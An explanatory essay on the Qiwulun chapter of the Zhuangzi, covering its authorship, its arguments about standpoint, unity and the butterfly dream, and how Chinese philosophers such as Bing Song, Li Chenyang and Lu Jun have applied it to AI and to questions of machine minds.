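# Zhuangzi's Qiwulun (Making All Things Equal) in Chinese Thinking on Machine Minds

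## What does the Qiwulun argue?

The *Zhuangzi* (莊子) is a Chinese philosophical book of stories, dialogues and short essays. Much of it probably dates from the Warring States period, the centuries of conflict that ended with China's unification in 221 BCE. It and the *Laozi* are the two founding works of Daoism. It is named after Zhuang Zhou, or Zhuangzi ("Master Zhuang"), who seems to have lived in the fourth century BCE and about whom almost nothing is certain. The Qiwulun (齊物論) is the second chapter, and many readers regard it as the philosophical core of the book. It examines where judgements of right and wrong come from, argues that each depends on the standpoint of whoever makes it, and describes a way of living with that conclusion.

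Every modern copy of the *Zhuangzi* derives from the edition of Guo Xiang, a commentator who died in 312 CE. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi (Chuang-Tzu, 369—298 B.C.E.)*, he cut the collection from fifty-two chapters to thirty-three, removing material he thought repetitious or spurious. He sorted the rest into Inner Chapters (1–7), Outer Chapters (8–22) and Miscellaneous Chapters (23–33), and tradition attributes the Inner Chapters to Zhuang Zhou himself. In *Zhuangzi*, a translation with commentary, Eno (2010) finds one creative vision in the Inner Chapters but allows for several writers. In *The Philosophy of the Zhuangzi*, Valmisa (2024) prefers an "anthology hypothesis", on which many people wrote, combined and edited the material over centuries, and nobody can now establish Zhuang Zhou's role in it.

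Chapter 2 has its own authorship dispute. In 1936 the historian Fu Sinian argued that Shen Dao, a thinker at the Jixia academy in the state of Qi, wrote it. Chapter 33, a survey of the philosophical schools, reports that Shen Dao and his associates put "levelling the ten thousand things" first, and Fu took this to mean that an essay on levelling stood first in Shen Dao's book. Wang Yubin (王玉彬, 2023), in *齐物*, replies that levelling was a common theme of the age. He also points out that chapter 7 alludes to four questions a character asks in chapter 2, so removing chapter 2 from the Inner Chapters would put the others in doubt too. The British sinologist A. C. Graham held that we should think of whoever wrote the chapter as Zhuangzi, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi* repeats.

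### The title

The title combines *qi* (齊), to level or make even; *wu* (物), things; and *lun* (論), discourse, but the Chinese doesn't show how the characters group. Yang (2015), in *An Interpretation of Zhuangzi's Qiwulun*, explains that the title can be read as *qiwu-lun*, a discourse on the levelling of things, or as *qi-wulun*, the levelling of discourses about things, and so of disputes over right and wrong. Translators have to favour one reading. James Legge, whose translation appears beside the Chinese in the Chinese Text Project's *齐物论* (中国哲学书电子化计划), chose "The Adjustment of Controversies", while Eno chose "Treatise on Making Things Equal".

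The choice matters because one kind of levelling does not entail the other. A person can think that neither side in a quarrel has privileged standing and still think that the things they quarrel about differ greatly. Yang holds that the chapter contains both kinds. Its first half is mostly about judgements and the lines about unity are about things, but interpreters disagree about how the author gets from one to the other.

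### Losing "me"

The chapter opens with Nanguo Ziqi leaning on his armrest and gazing at the sky. He looks so vacant that his attendant asks whether a body can really become like withered wood and a mind like dead ashes. Ziqi answers, "I have lost me" (吾喪我). The Chinese uses two words for the first person, *wu* and *wo*, and here *wu* has lost *wo*. Wang Yubin takes *wo* to be the everyday self, which a person must overcome again and again but never simply abolishes. Later pages suggest that the self to be lost is the one that takes part in disputes and has views to defend.

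Ziqi explains himself through music. The pipes of man are bamboo flutes. The pipes of earth are the hollows in trees and hillsides, shaped like nostrils, mouths or mortars, each of which howls its own note when the wind passes. When the attendant asks about the pipes of heaven, Ziqi doesn't name another instrument. He says that something blows through ten thousand different things and lets each be itself, and then he asks who does the blowing. Editions differ over one character, so "lets each be itself" may instead mean that each thing "stops of itself", but in both versions he leaves his question unanswered.

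Graham interpreted this image as a description of human speech. People's hearts are hollows of different shapes, and the same breath comes out of them as contradictory opinions. On this reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, nobody can settle a dispute by appealing to heaven, because heaven blows through both sides.

The author then asks whether one of the body's hundred joints, nine openings and six organs rules the others, or whether they take turns as master and servant. The author allows that there may be a true ruler, but says nobody has seen its form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a reply to Mencius, the Confucian who held that the heart-mind naturally rules the person and that its inclinations should guide conduct. That is plausible, though no record survives of any exchange between the two men.

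### "This" and "that", right and wrong

According to the Qiwulun, everyone, even a fool, has a "formed mind" (成心) to follow as a teacher. Judging right and wrong before the mind has taken form would be like setting out for the state of Yue today and arriving yesterday.

Commentators have disagreed about this formed mind for seventeen centuries, and Cheng Wang (2024) traces the main positions in *Transcending Individual Traditions*. Guo Xiang took it to be the partial outlook that governs one person's conduct; it causes disputes, but nobody can do without it. The Tang-dynasty Daoist Cheng Xuanying thought it plain delusion. Two Song-dynasty scholars, Lü Huiqing and Lin Xiyi, read *cheng* as "complete" and took the complete mind to be a gift of heaven that lets people tell true from false. Their reading would restore the common standard that the rest of the chapter seems to take away. Guo Xiang's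 reading fits better with the next passage, where the Confucians and their great rivals, the Mohists (followers of Mozi), each affirm whatever the other side denies.

The central argument turns on a word that English cannot reproduce. *Shi* (是) means both "this" and "right". Its opposite is *fei* (非), "not this" or "wrong", when the subject is judgement, and *bi* (彼), "that", when the subject is position. The author moves between the two pairs as follows:

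1. Everything is a "this" from where it stands and a "that" from somewhere else.
2. The two words come into use together. "That" arises from "this", and "this" depends on "that".
3. Right and wrong behave in the same way. The view from there has its own right and wrong, and so does the view from here.
4. Are there then really a "this" and a "that", or are there not? The author asks and does not answer.

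In the terms of modern philosophy of language, *shi* is an indexical, a word like "here" or "now" whose reference shifts with the speaker.

Step 3 is the weak point. Two people who call the same cup "this" and "that" from opposite ends of a table do not disagree, but a Confucian who approves of lavish funerals and a Mohist who condemns them do disagree about the same funerals. The double meaning of *shi* cannot account for this difference, so the argument has to rely on the formed mind. If every verdict comes from a mind with a particular history, then everyone judges from some standpoint, but it does not follow that no standpoint is better than another. To show that, the author needs a later argument, that no judge could stand outside a dispute to settle it.

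### The pivot and "illumination"

The Qiwulun calls the place where "this" and "that" no longer find their opposites the pivot of the dao (道樞). Dao (道) is the way, either the course that things follow or a path of practice. Once the pivot sits in the centre of its ring, it can respond without end, because there is no end to what people call right or to what they call wrong. Someone who stands at the centre, which is not another position on the rim, still responds but no longer treats either of the opposed positions as the fixed one.

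The Qiwulun concludes that "nothing is better than illumination" (以明). Translators struggle with the phrase, which Eno renders as "opening to the light" and Legge as the proper light of the mind. Some paragraphs later, the Qiwulun explains it as refraining from insisting that "this is so" and lodging one's judgements in the ordinary, where "ordinary" means what is of use. On this reading, illumination is fairly practical. People go on calling things by their names and choosing one path over another, without assuming that their choices are right in any absolute sense.

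Illumination may be open to the same criticism that the author makes of everybody else. After describing how the sage holds things up to the light of heaven, the author adds that this too is *yin shi* (因是), to go by a "this". Eno reads the remark as a warning, since the claim to see in a new light is itself an assertion. Wang Yubin treats *yin shi* as the positive teaching of the whole chapter in a separate article, *作为“因是”的齐物*, which counts sixty-five uses of *shi*. He argues that people cannot live without affirming their own standpoint, but that they do harm when they treat it as what is "really" right, or right for all. On his reading, to go by the "this" is to let other beings affirm their own standpoints as well.

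### "The ten thousand things and I are one"

The Qiwulun then turns from judgements to things. A path forms because people walk it, and things are so because people call them so. However much a stalk differs from a pillar, or a leper from the famous beauty Xi Shi, the dao "connects them as one" (道通為一). The lines that readers quote most come a little later: Nothing in the world is larger than the tip of an autumn hair, and Mount Tai is small. Nobody lives longer than a dead infant, and Pengzu, who lived for centuries in Chinese legend, died young. Heaven and earth came into being together with me, and the ten thousand things (萬物, meaning everything there is) are one with me.

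The line "the ten thousand things and I are one" is often quoted alone, as a creed. In the chapter, a puzzle immediately follows it. If everything is already one, there seems to be nothing left to say, yet calling it one is already saying something. The one and the statement about it make two, and those two and the original one make three. Even a skilled calculator could not finish the count from there, and the author advises against starting it.

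Even if the words are also part of the one, calling everything "one" still picks it out and says something about it, and speech of that kind works by division. Eno concludes that the author is criticising the doctrine. He prints the paradoxes in quotation marks, heads the passage "Critique of the monistic paradoxes", and notes that elsewhere the book credits several of them to Hui Shi, a logician and Zhuangzi's friend. The quotation marks are an editor's decision, since classical Chinese had none. The author may still believe in the unity of things and think that nobody can state it. Either way, a reader cannot take the line about unity out of the passage and use it as a settled premise.

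### The butterfly

The chapter ends with Zhuang Zhou dreaming that he is a butterfly, fluttering about happily and unaware that he is Zhou. He wakes and is unmistakably Zhou again. He does not know whether Zhou dreamt he was the butterfly or the butterfly is now dreaming it is Zhou. Retellings tend to stop at this doubt, but the original has two more sentences: there must be a distinction between Zhou and the butterfly, and this is what "the transformation of things" (物化) means.

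Zhou cannot tell whether he is the man or the butterfly, yet he still infers that there must be a distinction between them. If they were the same, neither could turn into the other. Valmisa takes this to mean that neither state is the original from which the other departs, and that one should be wholly a butterfly when a butterfly and wholly a person when a person.

### What does "equal" mean?

If *qi* means sameness, the chapter teaches that differences are unreal or superficial. The lines on unity are good evidence for this reading, and so is the author's ranking of the knowledge of the ancients. The highest held that no things had yet begun to exist, the next that there were things without boundaries, and the next that there were boundaries without right and wrong, so the ranking falls as more differences are recognized. Yang sees insight in the wish to overcome a fragmented view of the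 world, but he thinks this teaching gives up too much. He cites against it an old line from Mencius, that it is the nature of things to be unequal, and warns that a philosophy which denies this drifts away from actual beings.

Guo Xiang preferred to read the equality as equal worth. Each thing has its own nature, which determines its value, so nobody should judge it by the nature of something else. The giant Peng bird of chapter 1 and the small birds that laugh at it therefore have equal worth. The hair and the mountain fit this reading, as does the author's remark that everything is in some way acceptable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. The first is political. On Guo's reading, everyone should accept their place in the existing hierarchy, so a doctrine that sounds radical ends up forestalling criticism. The second is logical. If all views are equal, the author's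 own is no better than the Confucians', which Zhuangzi does not accept. The second objection is strong, though perhaps not decisive, because the author contrasts great knowledge with small but also wonders whether human speech differs at all from the chirping of fledglings.

A reader can also take *qi* to mean difference without rank. Equal worth implies a scale on which everything rates the same, and this reading has no such scale. The best evidence for it is the passage on the pipes of heaven, where one wind blows through all the hollows and each makes its own sound, though the last lines of the butterfly dream are nearly as good.

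Wang Yubin defends a version of it by contrasting Zhuangzi with Shen Dao. In chapter 33, Shen Dao's school teaches that the great dao can embrace all things but cannot tell them apart. Shen Dao therefore wanted people to abandon knowledge, discard the self and move only when pushed, like a feather in the wind or a turning millstone. He said that a clod of earth never loses the dao. His contemporaries laughed at this as a teaching for the dead. Wang connects it with Shen Dao's politics, in which law does for subjects what the dao does for things, and in both cases the individual counts only as a piece of the whole. A surviving fragment defines law as the means of levelling the movements of the world.

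Wang argues that Zhuangzi's levelling rests on the verb "connects" in "the dao connects them as one". On this reading, the dao is an openness in which different things can reach one another, and "one" describes how they stand there together, each singular and none above the rest. Ziqi likewise does not discard his self when he loses "me", since he comes out of his trance into a world full of sound. Wang takes from the philosopher Ding Yun a contrast with Shen Dao, whose levelling leaves no distinctions between things. In Zhuangzi, things remain distinct even as they transform.

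This works well for the pipes and the butterfly, but less well for the mind like dead ashes or the ranking of the ancients, either of which Shen Dao could have accepted. Some scholars, including Cao Feng, think that Zhuangzi adopted Shen Dao's levelling in full. Wang answers them by citing the verdict in chapter 33 that Shen Dao "did not know the dao". But Wang himself attributes that verdict to Zhuangzi's later followers, so it is evidence of how early readers separated the two thinkers, and only indirect evidence of what the author of chapter 2 meant.

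Zhang Taiyan (1869–1936), a philologist and anti-Qing revolutionary, gave the reading its modern form. While imprisoned for sedition from 1903 to 1906, he studied the scriptures of Yogacara, a Buddhist school that explains the world of experience through the workings of consciousness. He published his commentary on the Qiwulun in 1910. *Equalisation as difference* (Murthy 2007) places it among the political arguments of the day. Reformers, revolutionaries and anarchists all appealed to a "universal principle" under which particular people and actions fell, and most of them saw history as progress. Zhang wanted an equality that needed no such principle. It went beyond seeing all sentient beings as equal and required thinking of things without the concepts that sort them. His formula was 以不齊為齊, "taking the unequal as equal", which lets things keep their differences instead of imposing a common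 measure on them.

The chapter's passage on the pipes of heaven clearly supports the respect for difference. The chapter gives no such clear support for the psychology, in which Zhang identified the formed mind with the "seeds" that, in Yogacara, past actions plant in a storehouse consciousness. Cheng Wang defends this as a dialogue between traditions, but reports that critics accused Zhang of misunderstanding both Yogacara and Kant. Cai (蔡, 2024), in *莊子向左轉？*, finds another source for the formula in Guo Xiang, who refused to posit any origin or centre behind things and stressed their differences on one level. If Cai is right, the distinction between equal worth and difference without rank is less sharp than it looks. Zhang could share Guo's view that the world has no centre without sharing his contentment with the social order.

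### Sceptic, relativist or mystic?

Interpreters also disagree about what the author thinks anyone can know. Sceptical readers, such as Lisa Raphals and Paul Kjellberg, compare Zhuangzi with the ancient Greek sceptics, who withheld final judgement and found peace of mind by doing so. The text's many unanswered questions support this reading, including those of Wang Ni, a character who will not claim to know the right place for every creature to live. So does the author's habit of doubting his own words. At one point he announces a statement, makes it, and then says he does not know whether he has said anything. The line "nothing is better than illumination" is harder to reconcile with the sceptical reading, because it sounds like advice based on knowledge.

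Relativists think the chapter gives no standpoint-free answer because none exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are many daos in nature, and none is singled out as the right one. The entry stops short of nihilism, since some choices may still be better than others, but our lives are too short to trace the justification to its end. *Self and the Dream of the Butterfly in the Zhuangzi* (2014) attributes to Chad Hansen the stronger view that nobody knows anything and no school has a privileged position. The article itself reads the chapter as centrally about the self and death rather than knowledge.

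Mystical readers take the doubts as preparation for recovering an undivided world. In their view, words have divided that world, and a person who stops relying on them can recover the whole. Ziqi's trance and the ranking of the ancients fit this reading well, but the "must" in the butterfly story fits it badly. Eno ascribes such a whole to Zhuangzi in his introduction, then reads "one with me" as a target of criticism. These positions are compatible if unity is something a person can practise rather than assert. Eno's favourite example suggests this. It is Cook Ding, the butcher of chapter 3, who guides his knife through the spaces in the ox without having to think about where they are.

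## How have Chinese philosophers applied the Zhuangzi to AI?

Much of the writing that applies the *Zhuangzi* to AI grew out of a project that the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, began in late 2017 to bring Chinese AI scientists and philosophers together for talks. Sixteen scholars spoke at a workshop at Peking University. The institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* describes how the philosophers raised questions and the scientists gave technical replies. The participants did not think the AI of the day could threaten human existence, but they expected it to blur the boundary between people and machines.

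The talks led to a Chinese book of more than 300 pages, which Citic Press published in March 2020. It had seventeen contributors, according to the Berggruen Institute's press release *Intelligence and Wisdom*. The Institute had asked participants what is central to human nature and whether that is changing, what ethical framework (if any) should regulate relations between people and machines, and which human values AI should learn. Many contributors worried about losing human autonomy. The Confucians seemed the most alarmed, because robots that care for the old intrude on the family, where Confucian ethics begins. Only two of the seventeen titles mention the dao or Daoism, and none mentions the *Zhuangzi*.

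In 2021, Springer published an English volume edited by Bing Song, who directs the Institute's China centre. *New Book*, a notice on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, lists an introduction and nine chapters, including the two on Daoism, by Robin Wang and Gai Fei. A library's catalogue entry for Song (2021) describes the authors as "nine leading Chinese philosophers", although two of them, Stephen Angle and Roger Ames, are American specialists in Chinese thought.

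### Humans hold no supreme place

In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song suggests that AI has caused less panic in China than in the West partly because of a long tradition of non-anthropocentrism, since Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place human beings above everything else. She starts with the *Yijing* (Book of Changes), the divination classic, in which humanity stands between heaven and earth. People have a special ability to learn from nature and help it flourish, but they remain part of it. She then quotes the *Laozi*, where man takes his law from the earth, the earth from heaven and heaven from the dao. Finally, she paraphrases Zhuangzi as teaching that humanity came into being along with heaven and earth, and that "the universe and man were one".

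This is the "one with me" line from the Qiwulun, though Song doesn't name the chapter. In the Chinese, a single speaker says that the ten thousand things are one with *me*. Song changes "me" to "man", which makes the line a statement about the species. Her version fits the *Yijing* scheme of heaven, earth and humanity better than the original does, but it leaves out the puzzle that follows, about whether anyone can call everything "one" without dividing it. The line only illustrates her argument, which she bases on the *Yijing*, the *Laozi* and the Buddhist teaching that all sentient beings are equal.

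Song draws two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. She writes that AI is not a "natural" development, so respect for natural ways of life should guide it and sometimes suppress it. This puts AI outside the unity of nature. But she also thinks that a tradition full of immortals can accept AI as one more kind of super-being, which gives it a place within that unity, and she reports that some Confucian and Daoist scholars would treat AIs as companions or friends. The line about the ten thousand things doesn't resolve this tension, because it doesn't distinguish the natural from the artificial.

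Her explanation of Chinese attitudes is also shaky. She offers it as probable, cites no survey, and concedes that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China. She adds that many Chinese philosophers doubt that machines will surpass human intelligence. That reason for calm has become less convincing, and it has nothing to do with non-anthropocentrism.

An excerpt from *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, a collection on China and AI edited by Anna Greenspan, Bogna Konior, Benjamin Bratton and Amy Ireland, contains two further objections (Big Think, 2025). The first is that Song relies on schools whose early followers often condemned machines. This is the more damaging objection, because it suggests that she has drawn selectively on her tradition. The second is that talk of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese thought can easily serve business interests and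 geopolitical ambitions, which leaves open whether such arguments are true.

Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, a survey of Chinese AI ethics, finds traces of non-anthropocentrism in official documents. European Commission guidelines of 2019 give the human being a "moral status of primacy", whereas a Chinese position paper of 2022 calls for "people-centred" AI and does not mention primacy. But the Chinese phrase, 以人為本, literally means taking people as the root, which does not seem much less human-centred. Di Toro also quotes Song's introduction to the English volume, which summarises the Daoist view as "in the light of the Dao, all things are equal". This wording is closer to chapter 17 of the *Zhuangzi*, where things seen from the dao are neither noble nor base, than to anything in the Qiwulun.

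In "The Artificial Intelligence Challenge and the End of Humanity", a chapter in the same volume, Li Chenyang uses "the end of humanity" to mean the end of humanity's claim to be special. Copernicus took the earth out of the centre of the universe, Darwin undermined the belief that God made people in his image, and Freud cast doubt on the rule of reason. People could still base the claim on intelligence, but now machines have that too. Li thinks engineers can copy into AI any trait that people call uniquely human. In a passage Di Toro quotes, he suggests that Daoism is readier than many other philosophies to accept this, because it finds "differences without distinction" between humanity and other things.

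That phrase would summarize the Qiwulun well if "equal" is read as difference without rank. Li, however, takes his support from the *Laozi*, where understanding others is intelligence and understanding oneself is wisdom. He observes, in a short argument from silence, that Laozi does not stress what is distinctive about humans.

Li opens the chapter with a Daoist argument that humans have no special status, yet he wants advanced AI to have the benefit of humanity as its primary goal, with rules built on that principle. This need not be a contradiction, since a species can look after its own interests without believing that it has a unique essence. But the Daoist premise doesn't support putting humans first, so Li turns to Confucian ethics, especially "graded love", Mencius's teaching that a good person is affectionate to family, humane to people in general and careful with things. This brings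 back a ranking, which lets Li accept some AIs as moral beings without having to treat them as equals.

### Do machines belong among the ten thousand things?

The *Zhuangzi* refers to everything that exists as the "ten thousand things," which gives the question of machines a form it lacks in Western debates about consciousness. Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, the introduction to *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, presents a choice between seeing a machine as one of the ten thousand things that share in the dao and seeing it as a rupture in the order that links heaven, earth and humans.

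The Qiwulun offers slight support for the first answer, since it describes the dao as connecting a stalk and a pillar as one, and pillars are made by people. Song did not use this example in a 2025 lecture at the University of Tokyo. Instead, Song (2025), in *Ideas for a Changing World*, defines *wu* (物, things) as tangible entities in general, including man-made ones. AI systems are therefore *wu*, and she calls them "active" *wu* because they learn, adapt, store memories and make decisions. She argues that humans should treat them as companions, with each side shaping the other. Under this definition, the worry in her earlier essay that AI is not natural does not arise.

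Her slides quote the *Laozi* and two later Confucians, Zhang Zai and Wang Yangming. They don't quote the *Zhuangzi*, though the phrase 道物无际 ("no boundary separates the dao from things") resembles a line in chapter 22.

The idea of companionship comes from Zhang Zai, an eleventh-century thinker who called all people his brothers and sisters and all things his companions. According to China Youth Daily's entry on the saying, his reason was that people and things both form from the vital force of heaven and earth and so have the same nature. Song credits the political scientist Yao Zhongqiu with first applying this to AI, in a chapter of the 2020 volume. The chapter's title, 人工智能，吾与也, adapts Zhang's line to make artificial intelligence the companion.

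According to Yan, in *Do AIs Long for a Self-Generating World?*, Yao traces Western fear of AI to a creation story. In this story, God is the master of the humans he makes and, like any master, expects his servants to rebel. People who grow up with it expect the same of whatever they make. China had no such creator, so Yao sees no reason to assume that a conscious AI would hate its makers. He thinks it might even be better for AI to become conscious, since humans could then guide it towards a mature moral sense, as they do with one another.

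Yao may be right about where the fear comes from, but that would not show that it is unfounded. How an AI behaves depends on how people build and train it, whatever myths they grew up with. Neither Yan's account nor the line from Zhang Zai depends on the *Zhuangzi*. Zhang bases kinship on a common substance, which is a positive theory of what things are, and the Qiwulun is much more tentative about such theories.

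Robin Wang, who writes as a Daoist philosopher, uses ancient Daoism to discuss the challenges of technology in *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?* (2021). Her answer to the title question is mostly no. In Di Toro's account, she argues that machines cannot flow like the dao because that flow relies on *shen* (神), a spirit that can inhabit the human body. She also argues that AI cannot grasp *ziran* (自然), the spontaneity that chapter 25 of the *Laozi* makes the law of the dao. But Wang thinks that by going beyond binary logic, machines might acquire what she calls "yinyang intelligence", an ability to respond to hidden forces and adapt to the unexpected.

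This claim is about what machines can do. It doesn't exclude them from the ten thousand things, since a stone lacks the kind of spirit Wang describes and is still one of them.

Robin Wang's later essay, *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (2026), makes a related contrast, again drawing on the *Laozi*, whose chapter 41 says that the bright dao appears dim. Wang argues that AI systems exist to maximise clarity, while people can hold back, leave a meaning open or stop before they reach a conclusion. Developers do train language models to admit uncertainty and decline some questions, so the contrast has to rest on Wang's further claim that machines cannot *choose* to dim themselves, rather than on outward behaviour. That claim depends on whether restraint that comes from training can count as a choice, and human restraint comes partly from training too, as Confucians would point out.

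Gai Fei's chapter, the other one on Daoism, starts from religious practice. Its Chinese title refers to *daojiao* (道教), Daoism as an organised religion, which took shape centuries after the Warring States. According to the excerpt in Big Think, Gai denies that Daoists were prejudiced in favour of the organic. Some alchemists rejected a diet of plants and swallowed crystals and metals instead, hoping to make their bodies as durable as metal. (The excerpt calls this inner alchemy, though eating minerals is usually called outer alchemy.) The example is good evidence that a Daoist could prefer metal to flesh, but weaker evidence about Daoist views of machines, because the alchemists were using metal to seek immortality for themselves as humans.

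The same excerpt appeals more directly to the *Zhuangzi*, suggesting that Cook Ding's effortless butchery resembles bottom-up machine learning, in which a system picks up patterns without explicit rules. It presents this as arguable, and the likeness is real but limited. Ding's story is about how a person acts well, and it would take another argument to show that a machine has a place in the dao because it learns in a similar way.

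### Equality as fairness among users

The one author here who names the Qiwulun and builds on it is Lu Jun, a doctoral student at Sichuan University. Lu complains that most studies of Zhuangzi and AI remain at the level of reflection and offer nothing that anyone could put into practice. Lu (2025), in *物物而不物於物*, takes its title from chapter 20, where Zhuangzi speaks of treating things as things without letting them treat you as one. Lu applies this to AI, which people should direct and never serve, and draws four principles for governing it from Daoist thought:

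- "the dao follows what is so of itself" (道法自然), which for Lu means energy-saving algorithms and respect for ecology
- "governing by non-action" (無為而治), which becomes AI that monitors and corrects its own conduct within ethical limits
- "equalising things" (齊物), which becomes algorithm audits, machine learning that meets fairness standards, and wide access to technology
- "the use of the useless" (無用之用), which becomes AI for the arts, mental health and education

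Lu treats the first as a central thesis of Zhuangzi's system, but it comes from chapter 25 of the *Laozi*. Robin Wang also uses this line.

For the third principle, Lu takes "equal" to mean equal worth. Lu writes that things still differ under this doctrine, but all have the same value in the dao. Lu concludes that developers should look for historical prejudice in their data, open their systems to audit and make sure that users of every background benefit. The inference is valid for people, since they are among the ten thousand things. But if all things have equal worth in the dao, so do oxen, rivers and perhaps the AI system itself, and Lu gives no reason why the principle should protect only users. The paper ends with an image of a circle with human dignity and value at its centre.

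The principle of equal worth is also too general to guide an audit. To judge whether a hiring system is fair, an auditor must decide whether to compare error rates, acceptance rates or something else, and these measures can conflict. Lu says that practical examples support the principle but describes none. Engineers could get all of these recommendations from existing work on algorithmic bias, without the *Zhuangzi*.

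Elsewhere Lu quotes the "one with me" line to illustrate common origin. Lu holds that AI inherits some of the naturalness of things because its algorithms and data depend on mathematics, physics and language, but that it is not a natural thing because human purposes shape its design and use. Lu treats the natural and the artificial more carefully than Song's essay does. But like Song, Lu takes the line as settled doctrine and does not mention the puzzle that follows it.

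Two other borrowings fit the chapter badly. Lu says that Zhuangzi exposed the danger of *wuhua* (物化), by which people turn into instruments, and offered the equality of things as the remedy. In modern Chinese, *wuhua* can mean reification, the Marxist term for treating people as objects. But in the Qiwulun it is the last word of the butterfly dream and means the transformation of things, which is not a danger. Lu also warns against "losing oneself in things" (喪己於物), a phrase from chapter 16, and calls for defending human subjectivity against algorithms. The Qiwulun, however, opens with Ziqi, who has lost "me" and is wiser as a result. The two losses may well be different, since Ziqi gives up a self that clings to its opinions rather than handing himself over to a tool. Lu does not discuss whether they differ, but anyone who uses this chapter to defend human subjectivity needs to.

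### The gardener and the machine heart

The idea of AI as a companion contrasts with the *Zhuangzi*'s best-known passage about technology, in chapter 12. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets an old man who waters his garden by carrying water from a well in a jar. Zigong tells him about a device that could irrigate a hundred plots in a day with little labour. The gardener scowls, then laughs. He says his teacher taught him that machines lead to machine affairs, and machine affairs lead to machine hearts (機心). He explains that a machine heart spoils a person's pure simplicity, which unsettles the spirit, and that the dao will not support someone whose spirit is unsettled. He already knows about the device but would be ashamed to use it.

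The word *ji* (機) is older than machines in the modern sense. The glossary in *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi* defines it as the trigger of a crossbow, what sets things in motion, opportunity and machine. A machine heart is therefore calculating, always looking for an advantage, and it belongs to the person who uses the machine. The gardener takes no position on whether the device has a mind or deserves respect. His warning is compatible with the view that machines are among the ten thousand things, but it challenges the easy optimism that often comes with that view.

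Lu gives the warning the most weight, arguing that people who rely on AI for convenience may lose their critical thinking and independent judgement, and that the danger grows when courts, lenders and governments let it make decisions about other people. Lu reads Zhuangzi as objecting to skill used for gain rather than to technology itself, and cites Cook Ding and a woodcarver who fasts before he cuts a bell stand as people whose skill brings them closer to the dao. Chapter 12 gives some support to a moderate view. When Zigong reports his meeting with the gardener, Confucius remarks that the gardener knows the one but not the two, and orders what is inside him but not what is outside.

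Li, who cites the story as chapter 11, rejects the gardener's reason for refusing the device. He grants that people lose their original state when they adopt new technology, and that nobody can have both. But he argues that refusing the device makes sense only if that original simplicity is essential to being human. In his view, people never had the essence they imagined, so they have nothing to mourn and should celebrate the change.

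The reply works against someone who defends a fixed human nature, but it is less clear that the gardener does. He talks about an unsettled spirit and about shame, and a person can notice that a habit makes him scheming and restless without having a theory of human essence. Li's premise also does not justify celebration. If there is no essence to lose, one reason for regret disappears, but that does not show that life with the machine is better.

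Neither Li nor Lu connects the gardener with the Qiwulun, where the same *ji* appears in a description of people in dispute. The author compares their words to a bolt shot from a crossbow trigger and says this is how they preside over right and wrong. In that passage, the mechanism that produces these judgments is already in the human mind, without any device.

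## Does the chapter undermine human standards for judging machine minds?

The Qiwulun's most direct attack on human standards is a conversation between Nie Que and Wang Ni. Nie Que asks whether Wang Ni knows what all things agree is right. Wang Ni answers, "How would I know that?" Nie Que asks whether he knows what he doesn't know, and then whether things have no knowledge at all, and gets the same answer each time. Wang Ni agrees to say something anyway, but warns that what he calls knowing may be ignorance, and the reverse.

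He offers cases. A person who sleeps in a damp place wakes with a bad back and half his body numb, but a loach doesn't. A person up a tree shakes with fear, but a monkey doesn't. People eat livestock, deer eat grass, centipedes enjoy snakes, and owls and crows like mice. Men admire Mao Qiang and Li Ji, two famous beauties, but fish dive at the sight of them, birds fly off and deer bolt. Which of these creatures, Wang Ni asks, knows the right place, the right taste or the right beauty? From where he stands, he adds, humaneness, rightness and the paths of *shi* and *fei* (right and wrong) are a hopeless tangle. His argument runs roughly as follows:

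1. What suits one kind of creature can hurt, disgust or frighten another.
2. Each kind judges places, food and beauty by what suits it.
3. No kind can show that its own preference is right for all the others.
4. So nobody knows the right place, taste or beauty for the whole world, and the same goes for right and wrong.

The passage's conclusion goes further than its examples support. One person can know both that damp ground is good for loaches and that it is bad for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind (Heart-Mind) in Chinese Philosophy* makes this point, and therefore interprets the passage as more than simple relativism. On its reading, an animal's size, needs and powers determine which features of the world it notices. These features make up its *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a creature experiences it. People have an Umwelt too, so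 there may be things that no human being could detect.

### The same argument about machines

Someone could build a parallel argument about minds. What follows is a reconstruction, since Wang Ni speaks only of living creatures:

1. People test for a mind by looking for language, self-awareness and feeling, which they know from their own case.
2. Another kind of thing might have another kind of mind, which these tests would miss.
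3. Nobody can show that the human kind is the standard for all the others.
4. So a machine that fails the human tests may still have a mind.

The first premise is a fair description of practice. In *人工意识*, Lin Zuoquan (林作铨, 2025) reasons that human intelligence was the reference for AI, so human consciousness should be the reference for artificial consciousness. Lin also asks whether AI might have a machine consciousness unlike ours, which would be hard to recognise using a human reference.

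But human tests can also favor machines. A language model learns from human writing, so it does well at conversation, which a loach can't do at all. Anyone who gives up the human standard also gives up fluent conversation as evidence of a mind, and that fluency is a large part of why people suspect that chatbots have minds. Wang Ni's argument therefore weakens the case for machine minds as well as the case against them.

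A more serious problem is that Wang Ni can assume a loach has a standpoint, but the question here is whether a machine has one at all. A loach thrives in mud and dies on dry ground, so there is a right place for it. A server runs better in a cool, dry room, but a piano keeps better there too, and in both cases the benefit seems to belong to the owner. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) cites Moosavi's argument that machine learning does not bring AI any closer to having "a good of one's own".

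Other philosophers disagree. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that leading theories of well-being and of mental states together predict that some AI systems could have well-being without conscious experience. It also cites Ladak, who thinks sufficiently complex preferences and goals may be enough for moral standing. If either view is right, a machine could have something like the loach's standpoint. But the support for this comes from theories of well-being, and Wang Ni's cases add nothing to it.

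The Qiwulun does contain a broader idea of a standpoint, in which everything is a "this" from its own point of view. In one dialogue, the penumbra, a shadow's faint edge, asks the shadow why it keeps moving and stopping. The shadow replies that it depends on something else, which in turn depends on something else, and that it can't say why it acts as it does. A machine carrying out instructions is in a similar position. But if even a shadow has a standpoint, a machine's having one is not evidence that it has a mind.

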